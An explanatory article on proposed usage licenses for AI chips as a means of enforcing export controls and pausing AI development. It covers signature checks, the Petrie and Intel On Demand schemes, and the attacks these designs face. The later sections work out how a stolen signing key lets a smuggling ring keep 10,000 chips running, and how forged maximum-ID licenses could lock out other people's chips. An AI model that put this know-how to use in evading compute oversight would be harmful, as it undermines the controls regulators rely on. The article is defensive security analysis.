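# Forging signed usage licenses and offline license tokens for AI chips

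## What is a usage license for an AI chip, and are any in use?

A usage license for an AI chip is a small digital file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work or to run for a set time. When this allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at a fraction of its speed until its operator gets another license. These chips are the specialized processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that data centers use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The issuer of the licenses, called the authority, could be a regulator, the chip's maker or a group of states. As of December 2026 the idea exists only in proposals, although chip makers have sold loosely similar licenses for commercial reasons.

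A usage license is meant for the chip itself to read. It can be confused with an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad and is read by officials and companies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out this difference.

The most immediate use for usage licenses is enforcing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get them there anyway. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling before a Senate committee on December 3, 2026. If smuggled or stolen chips needed licenses, they would work only until their current allowance ran out, because the licensing authority would decline to renew it. Renewal could also depend on the owner's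 conduct. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the example of an owner who refuses to take part in a legally required verification. And if countries agreed to limit AI development, they could halt whole data centers by letting licenses lapse.

An AI chip that requires usage licenses stops working unless it keeps receiving them from an authority. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The owner of a smuggled chip could block a remote "off" command by unplugging the chip from the network or putting it in a room that no radio signal enters, but doing so wouldn't keep a licensed chip running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a 2024 design by the researcher James Petrie that works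 this way, with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which halts a piece of essential logic when its allowance reaches zero. If the authority won't issue a license, the owner can try to forge one, which means making a license that the chip accepts but the authority never issued.

### The cryptography behind a license

If an H100 in a data center needed usage licenses, which no real H100 does, its operator could receive a file with four entries: the chip's identity number, such as 4417; a license number, such as 12; an allowance of 4.4 × 10^15 clock cycles, or about thirty days at 1.7 billion cycles a second; and a signature, which is a long number that looks random.

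Without the signature, anyone could write such a file. The authority computes the signature from the other three entries using a secret private key, called the license-signing key. The chip stores the mathematically linked public key, called the verification key, and uses it to check that the signature matches the entries. If the operator changes a single digit of the allowance, the check fails. No ordinary computer can derive the license-signing key from the verification key in any useful time (a large quantum computer might), so it does no harm if the owner reads the verification key out of the chip. But if he could replace it with a public key of his own, he could sign his own licenses, so O'Gara and colleagues want the verification key stored in memory that nobody can modify.

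The chip cannot test who made the signature, so anyone who holds the license-signing key can produce license files that every chip with the matching verification key will accept.

A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job to a signature but uses one key instead of two. The sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, computes the tag again and compares. MACs need far less circuitry than signatures, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A chip that checked its licenses by MAC would have to contain the secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could forge licenses.

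Neither method proves that a message is new. License 12 remains genuine after the chip has used it up, so the operator could try to reuse it the next month, which is called replay. The chip can prevent this by rejecting license numbers it has already passed. Another remedy is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a random number, the operator forwards it to the authority, and the authority includes it in the license before signing. The chip then accepts only a license that contains that number.

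Licensing also depends on security features outside the license. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip runs beneath anything its customer loads. Chip makers sign it with a firmware-signing key, and a chip with "secure boot" checks that signature before it starts. If the license check is part of the firmware, a thief with the firmware-signing key doesn't need to forge licenses, because he can sign firmware that skips the check. In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a report on its identity, its firmware or its use, which an outsider can then verify. The H100 has both secure boot and attestation. However, Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share hardware, and Ansari, citing a report from the research institute RAND, notes that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. This is a serious gap for licensing, since the likely attacker is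 the chip's owner.

### What the meter counts

In most designs, an allowance of clock cycles limits how much one chip can be used, not how large an AI model someone may train. A meter on the chip tracks that chip's activity, and might count arithmetic operations, energy, running time or data moved to and from memory instead of clock cycles. According to O'Gara and colleagues, Petrie prefers clock cycles because they are easy to track, hard to tamper with and a fair proxy for the operations that training requires.

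The authority can cap an owner's total usage by counting the licenses it issues, but it can't tell from them whether the chips worked together on one large training run. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. A thirty-day license then covers about 10^21 operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and a run of that size would consume roughly 100,000 licenses. But 100,000 chips that spend the month on unrelated small jobs would consume the same number, and if the meter counts clock cycles, each chip's counter would end the month at the same figure in both cases.

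Recognizing a large training run requires knowing which chips worked together, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own mechanisms. One mechanism caps the number of chips that may exchange data with one another. Another classifies workloads by patterns such as steady peak load and characteristic traffic between chips. Ansari reports classifiers that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures, using readings such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. A few of the proposed meters would indicate a large training run better than a cycle counter would. For instance, a count of the data passing over the links between chips would rise during distributed training, though it would also rise when several chips jointly serve a model to users.

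Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over distant sites with slow connections, which weakens any rule that depends on finding a big cluster. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to weaken licensing less, because a chip needs its license wherever it is.

### Where the proposals came from

In a January 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed "operating licenses" for AI chips, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, much as a software company renews a product key. The worry at the time was that chips were being smuggled past export controls and that wider controls would hurt American firms. A hardened security module on each data center chip would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required a license, the license was too. They thought an early version could be deployed without new chip designs,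 as a firmware update to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, and tied to the terms of the export license. Later generations could add stronger protection against tampering, which they estimated would take leading chip firms at least 18 months, and up to four years, to develop.

Later in 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND named the idea "offline licensing", which is now the usual term, and broke it into parts: the license, the meter that tracks use, and the throttling when no valid license is present. "Offline" means that the chip can check a license without contacting the authority at that moment. According to Ansari's summary of the RAND scheme, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its performance. Kulp and colleagues compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for a fee.

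The 2025 paper by O'Gara and colleagues grew out of an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Kulp and Petrie co-wrote it, so it is better read as a continuation of their earlier work than as an independent check on it. It adds a short list of attacks, starting with forged licenses, and describes research on licensing for AI hardware as "nascent". Some of its open questions concern policy as much as engineering, including how large each allowance should be and how several governments sharing control would issue a license together. Smaller allowances give an authority tighter control but require operators to renew more often.

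### Where things stand in late 2026

Not much hardware has followed. In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative. On-chip metering, embedded off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing were all placed on the third step, "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The metering rating draws on earlier work by Barnett and colleagues, who judged on-chip mechanisms to be at low technological readiness and found no functional prototypes. Ansari relied on published literature and took the more cautious judgment where sources disagreed, so the ratings would not reflect an unpublished prototype inside a chip company. Still, the commercial precedents do little to contradict the finding, because they show that a chip can check a license but not that it would keep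 doing so if a state that held the chip tried to stop it.

Time is another obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that, once the new hardware is developed, it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have it. On those figures, work that began today would reach that point between 2032 and the end of 2034.

*How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds firmware-based offline licensing in three: those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart. The last is weak evidence of enthusiasm for licensing, since Scher and Thiergart list up to a hundred policies. The survey counts "kill-switches" separately and finds them in four proposals, but a kill switch that works by withholding renewal would be hard to distinguish from a license. Six of the eight proposals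 include offline licensing or a kill switch, and seven include on-site inspectors.

No law requires usage licenses. The US Chip Security Act, the bill people are most likely to mistake for such a law, concerns where chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The committee's March 2026 version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require, on exported advanced chips, a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be facility inspections, company attestations (statements by firms, unlike the signed chip reports described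 above) or location pings. With a ping, a chip answers a signal, and the delay limits how far away it can be. None of these would stop a chip from running. An authority that also issued licenses could refuse to renew a chip's license based on its pings, but the bill doesn't create one.

The act is not yet law. Its backers want it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it along with two other chip bills, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion will pass at up to 65 percent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation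 to rein in chip sales* (2026). Meanwhile, Nvidia has announced its own tracking measure to combat smuggling. On November 30, it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The committee's version of the bill might eventually lead to required usage licenses, because it tells the Commerce Department to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and allows it to require them later. The clauses that Rehman quotes do not mention usage licenses, and the final text may differ. If the department did decide to require usage licenses or something similar, the deadlines would let it wait until about four years after enactment, or the end of 2030 if the bill passes this month.

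## How does a chip check a license?

The most complete accounts of how an AI chip would check a usage license are designs on paper, including two by James Petrie. His 2024 design puts the license check in the firmware of existing chips, while his 2025 design builds it into the circuits of new ones. Intel has sold server processors that checked signed licenses before switching on extra features. In all three schemes, the chip checks the license's signature against a verification key, but the schemes differ in where they keep that key and how they recognize a license the chip has already used.

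### A single check in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest scheme that a chip maker could deliver within a year, ideally as an update to chips already in use. The license has the same entries as the example file for chip 4417: a device ID, a license ID, an allowance in clock cycles, and the authority's signature over all of it. The sample license in the paper allows 10^15 cycles. Dividing by the clock rate turns that into time:

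10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Nvidia gives a top clock rate of 1.755 billion cycles a second and a base rate of 1.125 billion for the version of the H100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The same license would last 6.6 days at the top rate and 10.3 days at the base rate. A data center with 10,000 chips would use up about one such license a minute.

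At power-on, secure boot confirms that the chip maker signed the firmware. The firmware then searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a license that passes four checks:

1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is reasonable, which rules out a negative number, for example.
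4. The signature fits both the license's contents and the authority's verification key.

Only the fourth check stops a forger. The owner can read the chip's device ID, which the authority needs to issue a license. He can also choose a high enough license ID and write in a plausible allowance. The device ID stops an owner from using one genuine license on many chips, and the license ID stops him from using it more than once on the same chip. O'Gara and colleagues compare licenses to temporary passwords. The comparison is right about expiry, but it could mislead readers into thinking that licenses must be kept secret. A license for one chip could be published on a website without helping the owner of any other chip.

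If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests a license and does no computation. If one passes, the chip records the license ID as used, then adds the license's cycles to its allowance, and only then starts work. If it started work before recording the ID, a power cut might prevent the ID from being saved, and the chip would accept the same license again. While the chip runs, the meter subtracts clock cycles from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and checks its memory for another license. Petrie suggests storing several licenses at once to avoid needless interruptions, though an owner could also save them up for use after a cutoff.

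Switching the chip off erases its remaining allowance. If chip 4417 restarts two days into a 6.8-day license, it loses the other 4.8 days and needs a new license. This is a nuisance for honest operators, but preserving the allowance through a restart is hard to secure. The chip would need memory that it can update constantly but its owner can't alter. With ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an old copy in which the allowance was still nearly full.

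The record of used licenses has the same weakness. If the owner can restore an older copy of it, the chip will accept its latest license again. Having the chip sign the record wouldn't help, because the older copy would have a genuine signature too. A safer place for the record is a set of eFuses. These are tiny links that a chip can burn but never restore, so a count stored in them can only go up. Chips may have few to spare, in which case each license would have to last longer. A chip with no suitable memory could instead rely on a fresh nonce at every start.

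The verification key sits inside the firmware file. The owner can't replace it with another key, because any change to the file would invalidate the chip maker's signature and the chip wouldn't start. This still falls short of the unmodifiable memory that O'Gara and colleagues ask for, since the chip maker can change the key by issuing new firmware. Changing the key would be useful if someone stole the license-signing key, but a thief with the firmware-signing key could also install his own verification key and issue himself licenses. The scheme therefore depends on two private keys, probably held by two organizations. Petrie wants a regulator to sign the licenses, because a chip maker might be reluctant to refuse its own customers. The chip maker could still distribute the signed files from its existing servers.

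Secure boot alone would also let an owner reinstall firmware from before licensing, which has a genuine signature, and run the chip without a license. The usual defense, called rollback protection, is a counter that holds the lowest firmware version the chip will accept and can only go up. Owners would raise this counter when they installed the licensing firmware, and would ideally prove it to the authority with an attestation. To get owners of chips already sold to install that firmware, Petrie suggests legal compulsion, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures are unlikely to sway a smuggler who already has the chips.

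According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has rollback protection as well as secure boot, so Petrie infers that it has the essential features for the scheme. It is unclear how much secure memory the chip has left for recording licenses. A more serious weakness is that the scheme depends on a single check, made on a chip that the attacker may physically possess. He could tamper with the meter's wiring, for instance, or with the mechanism that halts the chip. The chip could compare several of its clocks and discard the remaining allowance if they disagreed, but that protects only the meter. Petrie still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, mainly because physical attacks may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

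### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tries to stop attackers who have physical access to a chip by putting thousands of copies of the license check on it. (Ansari's survey dates this design to 2024.) Petrie calls the circuits that do the checking security blocks. Each controls a piece of essential logic, so the chip produces wrong results if a block locks. One block might control addition, and another might control a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1.

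When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a nonce of 128 random bits. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner forwards them to the authority, which signs a separate license for each one. The controller passes the licenses back to the blocks. Each block checks that its license has a valid signature and matches the nonce it generated, and if so, it adds a set amount to its allowance. The block then subtracts one for every operation it performs and stops when the allowance reaches zero. The controller needs little protection, since garbling or withholding licenses would only leave the chip locked.

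The nonce serves the same purpose as the firmware design's two ID numbers. It prevents the block from accepting an old license or one issued for the neighboring block, so the block doesn't need a permanent record of the licenses it has used.

A block could generate a nonce that the authority has signed before, but the chance is remote. Petrie imagines a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licenses per block per day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10^12 licenses (the paper has 36 × 10^12, apparently a slip). There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible nonces, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^-26. An attacker who could bias the random number generator would raise this chance, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

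A random nonce has another drawback, which the paper doesn't discuss. It doesn't identify the chip that produced it, and the blocks have no private key to sign it with. An owner with a thousand registered chips could therefore submit nonces from smuggled chips as if they came from the registered ones. The authority could limit this by counting nonces, or by asking for attestations from another part of the chip. Petrie proposes a variant to avoid relying on random numbers, and it would also help here. Its nonce consists of a permanent block ID and a count of the licenses used so far, so each license works only in a block that the authority can identify.

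For signatures, the main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a long-established method that needs little circuitry. It works with points on a curve, which follow a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone knows a starting point G. The authority's private key is a secret number d, and its public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. To sign a license, the authority condenses the contents into a number z, picks a fresh secret number k, and computes two numbers:

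r = the horizontal coordinate of kG

s = (z + rd) / k

Arithmetic on these numbers keeps only remainders after division by a fixed prime. The signature is the pair r and s. To check it, the block computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((z + rd)/s)G, which is kG, so its horizontal coordinate should be r. The block doesn't need d or k to do this, but a forger who doesn't know d has no practical way to find a pair that passes.

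The verification key is in mask ROM, a type of memory whose contents are built into the chip's physical pattern at the factory. Neither the owner nor a thief with the firmware-signing key can rewrite it. But the authority can't rewrite it either, so if someone stole the license-signing key, chips with the matching verification key would accept licenses forged with it for as long as the chips worked.

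The blocks take up very little space. Engineers have built ECDSA circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the random number generator adds few more. Petrie puts the total for a block at less than 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. If the blocks were as dense as the rest of the chip, they would cover about 4 of the 814 square millimeters that TechPowerUp lists for it. Fitting thousands of blocks into the layout could be harder than finding the area for them.

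To unlock such a chip by physical means, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the logic they control. One method is to cut and rejoin connections with a focused ion beam, but the common type of beam is too coarse for the smallest features on current AI chips. Another is glitching, which causes an error by disturbing the voltage or firing a laser at the moment of the check. Suppose, generously, that an attack on any one block succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, that a single failure ruins the chip, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of getting through all 10,000 blocks is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie is mainly concerned with attackers who want to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which would take up to 100 million successful attacks.

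However, the assumption of independence makes the design look more secure than it is. Identical blocks share the same flaws, so an attacker who found a reliably exploitable flaw might use it on all of them. Petrie proposes countering this by varying the timing of the checks and putting several kinds of block on each chip.

Forged signatures are an extreme case of this problem. Each block has its own nonce and so needs its own license, but if all the blocks have the same verification key, one license-signing key can sign for all of them. Anyone with that key could produce 10,000 licenses for a chip in seconds on a laptop, and every block would accept its license while working as designed. Having many blocks makes a physical attack thousands of times harder because the attacker has to repeat it for each block, but signing another license takes almost no computation.

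Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole the key could bypass the mechanism completely, and recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch. Other suggestions are to require several parties to cooperate in signing, and to include some blocks that use other signature algorithms or don't rely on public keys.

All this also makes the design more demanding for honest operators. After a restart, a chip with the firmware design could use a spare license from its memory, but security blocks generate new nonces and must wait for the authority to sign them. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 nonces take up 160 kilobytes per chip. Petrie's estimate of about 10 kilobytes matches a chip with several hundred blocks. Sending out even 10 kilobytes could worry the operator of a data center with no outside connections, because random numbers look the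 same as encrypted data and could hide a leak.

### Intel On Demand

Intel built its scheme, first called Software Defined Silicon, for sales rather than governance. Intel's product page lists it for the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors. Customers could pay once to unlock a feature or pay according to use. Most of the features were accelerators, circuits that speed up particular jobs such as compressing or moving data. They were built into the processor but stayed off until the customer paid. A processor without any license still worked as an ordinary processor.

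Intel engineer David Box told Linux developers that activating a processor feature required two files (Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*). The first, the authentication key certificate, supplies a key that the processor stores in its internal non-volatile memory and uses to check licenses. The second, the capability activation payload, is the license itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the processor's hardware validates the license with the stored key, and the feature becomes fully active after a cold reboot.

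Intel (2022) published a license format similar to Petrie's. It includes a 64-bit license ID and the processor's inventory number, which has the same role as a device ID. Instead of Petrie's allowance, it has codes for the features to unlock and an entry that marks the license as one-time or metered.

The processor also stores a 384-bit hash, or short fingerprint, of an ECDSA key that belongs to the server's manufacturer. The key itself apparently comes with the license, in which case the processor can hash the key, compare the result with the stored hash, and then use the key to check the signature. So the verification key wasn't fixed at the factory, whereas in Petrie's security blocks it would be. The processor did authenticate the key certificate before accepting it, presumably with another key that Intel had built in. Anyone who held the matching private key could have approved their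 own license-signing key.

Buying a feature was much like applying for a license for an offline chip. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes how the owner reads the processor's inventory number, enters it on a website with an authorization code, downloads and installs a file called an activation key, and switches the server off and on. The processor checked the license by itself.

It also counted failed attempts. The installation tool that Intel (2022) released stops once the count reaches the processor's limit, and the user must then switch the machine off and on to reset the count. The limit is a three-bit number, so it can't exceed seven. Limits like this work well for short passcodes, which an attacker might otherwise guess, but they add little to a digital signature, because guessing one is already infeasible and a forger with the signing key would succeed on the first attempt.

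Replay matters less when a license is permanent, because installing it twice on the same processor unlocks nothing new and the inventory number keeps it from working on another. But it becomes a problem if the seller gives refunds. An Intel patent application, *Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, Berent and colleagues, 2022), considers a customer who gets a refund for an unused license and installs it later. It proposes giving each license a version number, which must be higher than the processor's own for the processor to accept it. The processor raises its number whenever it accepts a license, so the refunded one goes out of date once the customer installs another. This is nearly the same as Petrie's rule that license IDs must rise. A patent application doesn't prove what Intel shipped, but such a rule would explain why Lenovo requires customers to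 install activation keys in the order they acquired them.

Customers could also move features from a broken processor to its replacement. Lenovo's website issued a new activation key once the owner entered both inventory numbers, and none of the listed steps disabled the features on the old processor. A company selling accelerators can tolerate the occasional customer who lies about a broken part, but the same procedure would give smugglers a loophole if an authority used it to try to stop them.

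Under the metered licenses, the processor counted the time for each feature, by default in units of one second, and reported the totals in a file called a meter certificate. The customer was billed based on these totals, whereas Petrie's scheme deducts use from an allowance and halts the chip when the allowance runs out.

On Demand was unpopular with customers, who objected to paying again for hardware they had already bought. Intel archived its public code repository for the scheme on November 10, 2025, according to TechSpot, and removed most of the related documents from its website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the next generation of Xeon processors doesn't have On Demand. None of these reports mentions forged licenses. A forger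 would have saved only the price of the features, so the scheme was never much of a target.

| | Petrie's firmware design (2024) | Petrie's security blocks (2025) | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the verification key sits | In the signed firmware | In mask ROM in every block | Its hash is in the processor's non-volatile memory; the key apparently comes with the license |
| What stops replay | License IDs must rise, and the chip records the highest one used | A fresh 128-bit nonce for each license | The inventory number ties a license to one processor; the patent application adds rising version numbers |
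| What the chip meters | Clock cycles, counting down to a halt | Operations in each block, counting down to a halt | Nothing for one-time licenses; time per feature for metered ones, counting up for billing |
| What happens at power-off | The chip loses its remaining allowance but can start again with an unused stored license | Every allowance returns to zero, and every block needs a new license | Licenses remain in memory, and features stay unlocked |

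## What could someone who forges licenses do?

Someone with a license-signing key can keep any chip with the matching verification key running for as long as they like, whatever the authority decides. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes licensing as a pause button for AI development, calls forgery "a key enforcement risk".

### Filling in the fields

In Petrie's firmware design, the forger chooses three entries before he signs.

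A forger can license any chip whose owner sends him its device ID, without touching the chip. If he sells licenses, the authority's protection against copying helps him, because customers can't share one license between several chips.

The forger can also choose the size of the allowance, up to any limit the chip enforces. If the allowance were a 64-bit number with no further limit, a single license could cover 1.8 × 10^19 cycles, or 344 years at 1.7 billion cycles a second. In practice it would last until the next restart, which erases the allowance. If the chip limited each license to one week, the forger would just have to sign more of them.

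The forger picks any license ID higher than the last one the chip used. With security blocks, the owner sends the nonces to the forger instead of to the authority.

Device IDs, license IDs and nonces stop owners from copying or reusing a genuine license. A forger doesn't need to do either, because he can make a new license for each chip whenever one is required.

Nonces hinder an attacker who can use the authority's signing machine for an afternoon but can't copy the key. With the firmware design, he could sign a year's worth of licenses in that time, since he knows the device IDs and can choose the license IDs in advance. He couldn't do this for security blocks, because each future license needs a nonce that the block hasn't generated yet.

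Future licenses may have more entries. Petrie suggests they could permit only approved workloads or one particular AI model. A forger would fill in whatever model they wanted to run.

### Ten thousand chips for a year

Suppose a smuggling ring has 10,000 chips that require licenses and wants to run them for a year. It uses licenses like Petrie's sample, which lasts 6.8 days:

365 days ÷ 6.8 days ≈ 54 licenses per chip

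54 × 10,000 chips = 540,000 licenses

An ordinary laptop can compute thousands of ECDSA signatures a second. Even at 1,000 a second, it would sign a year's supply of licenses for the ring in nine minutes. Each license would take up about 90 bytes, most of it signature, so the year's supply would come to less than 50 megabytes. The ring would want spares, because every restart uses up a license, but signing ten times as many would take only an hour and a half.

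Security blocks would require the forger to sign many more licenses. If each of 10,000 chips had 1,000 blocks, and each block needed two licenses a day, he would have to sign 20 million a day, or about 230 a second. One computer could still do this. He would be more inconvenienced by needing the key all year, along with a way to carry nonces from the chips to the key and licenses back.

Physical tampering takes far more work because the attacker has to repeat it on every chip. If a technician needed one working day to defeat the license check on a chip, 10,000 chips would take 40 person-years. Doubling the number of chips would take another 40 person-years of tampering, but a forger could do it with another nine minutes of computing. This is why Petrie considers it most important to stop attacks that work on thousands of chips with little effort.

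There are other such attacks besides forgery. If the chip maker released firmware with a flaw that let users skip the license check, those users could share the method as software. The maker could fix the flaw in the next release, but an owner of smuggled chips wouldn't install it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that governance mechanisms built into AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws unless there is a major effort, which could include replacing millions of insecure chips. If that is right, many attackers wouldn't need to forge a license, however well the authority guarded its key.

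### Locking out someone else's chips

A forger might also be able to shut chips down. Petrie doesn't describe this attack, but it follows from his rule that a chip accepts only license IDs above the highest one it has used.

Suppose license IDs are 64-bit numbers, as they were in Intel's format. The attacker signs a license for chip 4417 with a tiny allowance and the largest possible ID, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. The chip accepts the license, records the ID, uses up the allowance and halts. When the authority sends license 13, the chip rejects it, as it would any other license the authority could send, because no ID can be higher than the recorded one.

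If the chip keeps its record in eFuses, which it can't reset, the damage is permanent. Otherwise the chip maker might be able to repair the chip with new firmware that resets the record.

To harm someone else's chip, an attacker needs the license-signing key, the chip's device ID, and a way to put the forged license into the memory where the chip looks for licenses. The last is the hardest to get from outside. He could get it by breaking into the data center's management system, or into the server that distributes licenses, which would let him reach many chips at once.

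A chip could probably prevent the attack by also refusing any license ID more than, say, 100 above its last. O'Gara and colleagues describe IDs that go up by one each time, so genuine licenses would still work, but an attacker could never reach the top of a 64-bit range.

In Petrie's variant of the security-block design with a permanent counter, each license uses up one bit of write-once memory. Petrie suggests 2,000 bits, enough for daily licenses over five years. Someone with the key and access to the chip could presumably use up all the bits in one sitting by feeding each block 2,000 forged licenses. Petrie's main design isn't vulnerable in this way, because its blocks keep no record of past licenses.

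A saboteur could also disable every chip by destroying all copies of the license-signing key, a risk that Petrie lists separately. Each chip would stop permanently when its allowance ran out.

### What a forged license can't do

Forging licenses is cheap compared with buying and running the chips. If each chip cost $25,000, the smuggling ring would have spent $250 million on its 10,000 chips. If each drew 700 watts, as the most powerful version of the H100 can, the chips would need 7 megawatts before cooling. The ring would also need engineers to run them. A site of this size is hard to hide. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, though power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation.

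The stolen signing key doesn't give the forger access to anyone else's data, because it can't decrypt anything. A company's AI model stays as private as it was before the theft. The forger also can't use the key to change the chip's firmware, because the chip checks firmware against a different key. Any other restrictions on the chip, such as a cap on how many chips it may exchange data with, stay in force.

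### How the license-signing key compares with other keys

For chips that check licenses in firmware, the firmware-signing key is the more valuable key to steal. A thief could use it to sign firmware that removes the license check or reports false usage figures. If he could get his firmware onto other people's chips, he could also try to spy on them. Petrie warns that an employee of the chip maker could do much the same without stealing the key, by hiding a backdoor in the official firmware.

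With security blocks, the license-signing key matters more, because new firmware can't remove the check but a forged license still satisfies it.

An attestation key is much less useful, because it can't sign licenses and each chip has a different one. But it can help an owner obtain a genuine license by fraud. O'Gara and colleagues describe an owner who copies one chip's key to a second chip in a different place, so that the second chip can answer location checks as if it were the first. If the authority renewed licenses only for chips in permitted countries, a smuggler could keep the second chip in a permitted country, receive a genuine license for the first, and run the first elsewhere. He would have to extract a key from every chip he wanted to run, so the cost would grow with the number of chips, as it does with physical tampering.

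### When other rules outrank the license

A forged license would be less powerful on a chip with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. In this proposed design, a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors the AI chip and blocks work that breaks a set of rules. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists a license requirement as one possible rule. Others could limit the size of a training run or its dataset.

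According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second processor, called the guarantee processor, checks the signatures on updates it receives. It also signs certificates to show that its chip has met the rules, using its own private key, which is much like an attestation key.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) sketch how a group of major states could control the rules. Every state would have to sign a change. Each version would expire after a period such as three months, and a chip whose rules had expired would lock. If the states couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one.

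Suppose the rules forbid training runs above 10^26 operations and require a license. A forged license satisfies only the license requirement, so the chip still blocks runs above the limit. When the rules expire, the forger has to install the next version or let the chip lock. That version could include a new key for verifying licenses, which would make the stolen key useless. But someone who held all the states' update keys could delete the license requirement.

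However, licenses may address conduct that a chip's automatic rules can't. A chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether its owner failed a safety audit or is looking for software flaws to exploit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore describes licenses as a way for people to respond to what an owner has done away from the chip. A forger would escape those human decisions even if the chip still enforced every automatic rule.

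The same paper suggests that a chip without a license could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" instead of shutting down. The chip might still work in small clusters, or run AI models the authorities had approved as safe. Many owners would then have no reason to forge licenses. People who wanted to develop large new models would gain the most from forgery.

### Is whoever holds the key the authority?

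*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) calls the license-signing key "the locus of governance authority". It proposes that the people affected by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, should decide how much computing the agent may use. People support or oppose the agent by contributing a special currency, and a formula turns the result into a computing budget, which the chip receives as a signed license.

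The formula favors broad support over wealth. For each side, it adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and one objector gives 36. The supporters score (5 × 2)^2 = 100 and the objector scores 36, so the agent may run if it meets the other conditions, even though the objector gave more than all the supporters combined.

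The chip checks only the license, so even if the objector had won, someone with the key could have signed a license and the agent would have run. This is why Chandra and colleagues treat the choice of who holds the key as a basic assumption of their scheme. They suggest a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholder representatives who must sign together.

Their claim is right about what the chip obeys, but it overstates the power the key gives its holder. In their own design, the hardware has a separate ceiling on the computing budget that no license can exceed. This ceiling would also limit a forger, unless it applied to each license separately, in which case he could sign another. The key also works only while the chip accepts its signatures, so anyone who can replace the verification key can make the forger's key useless.

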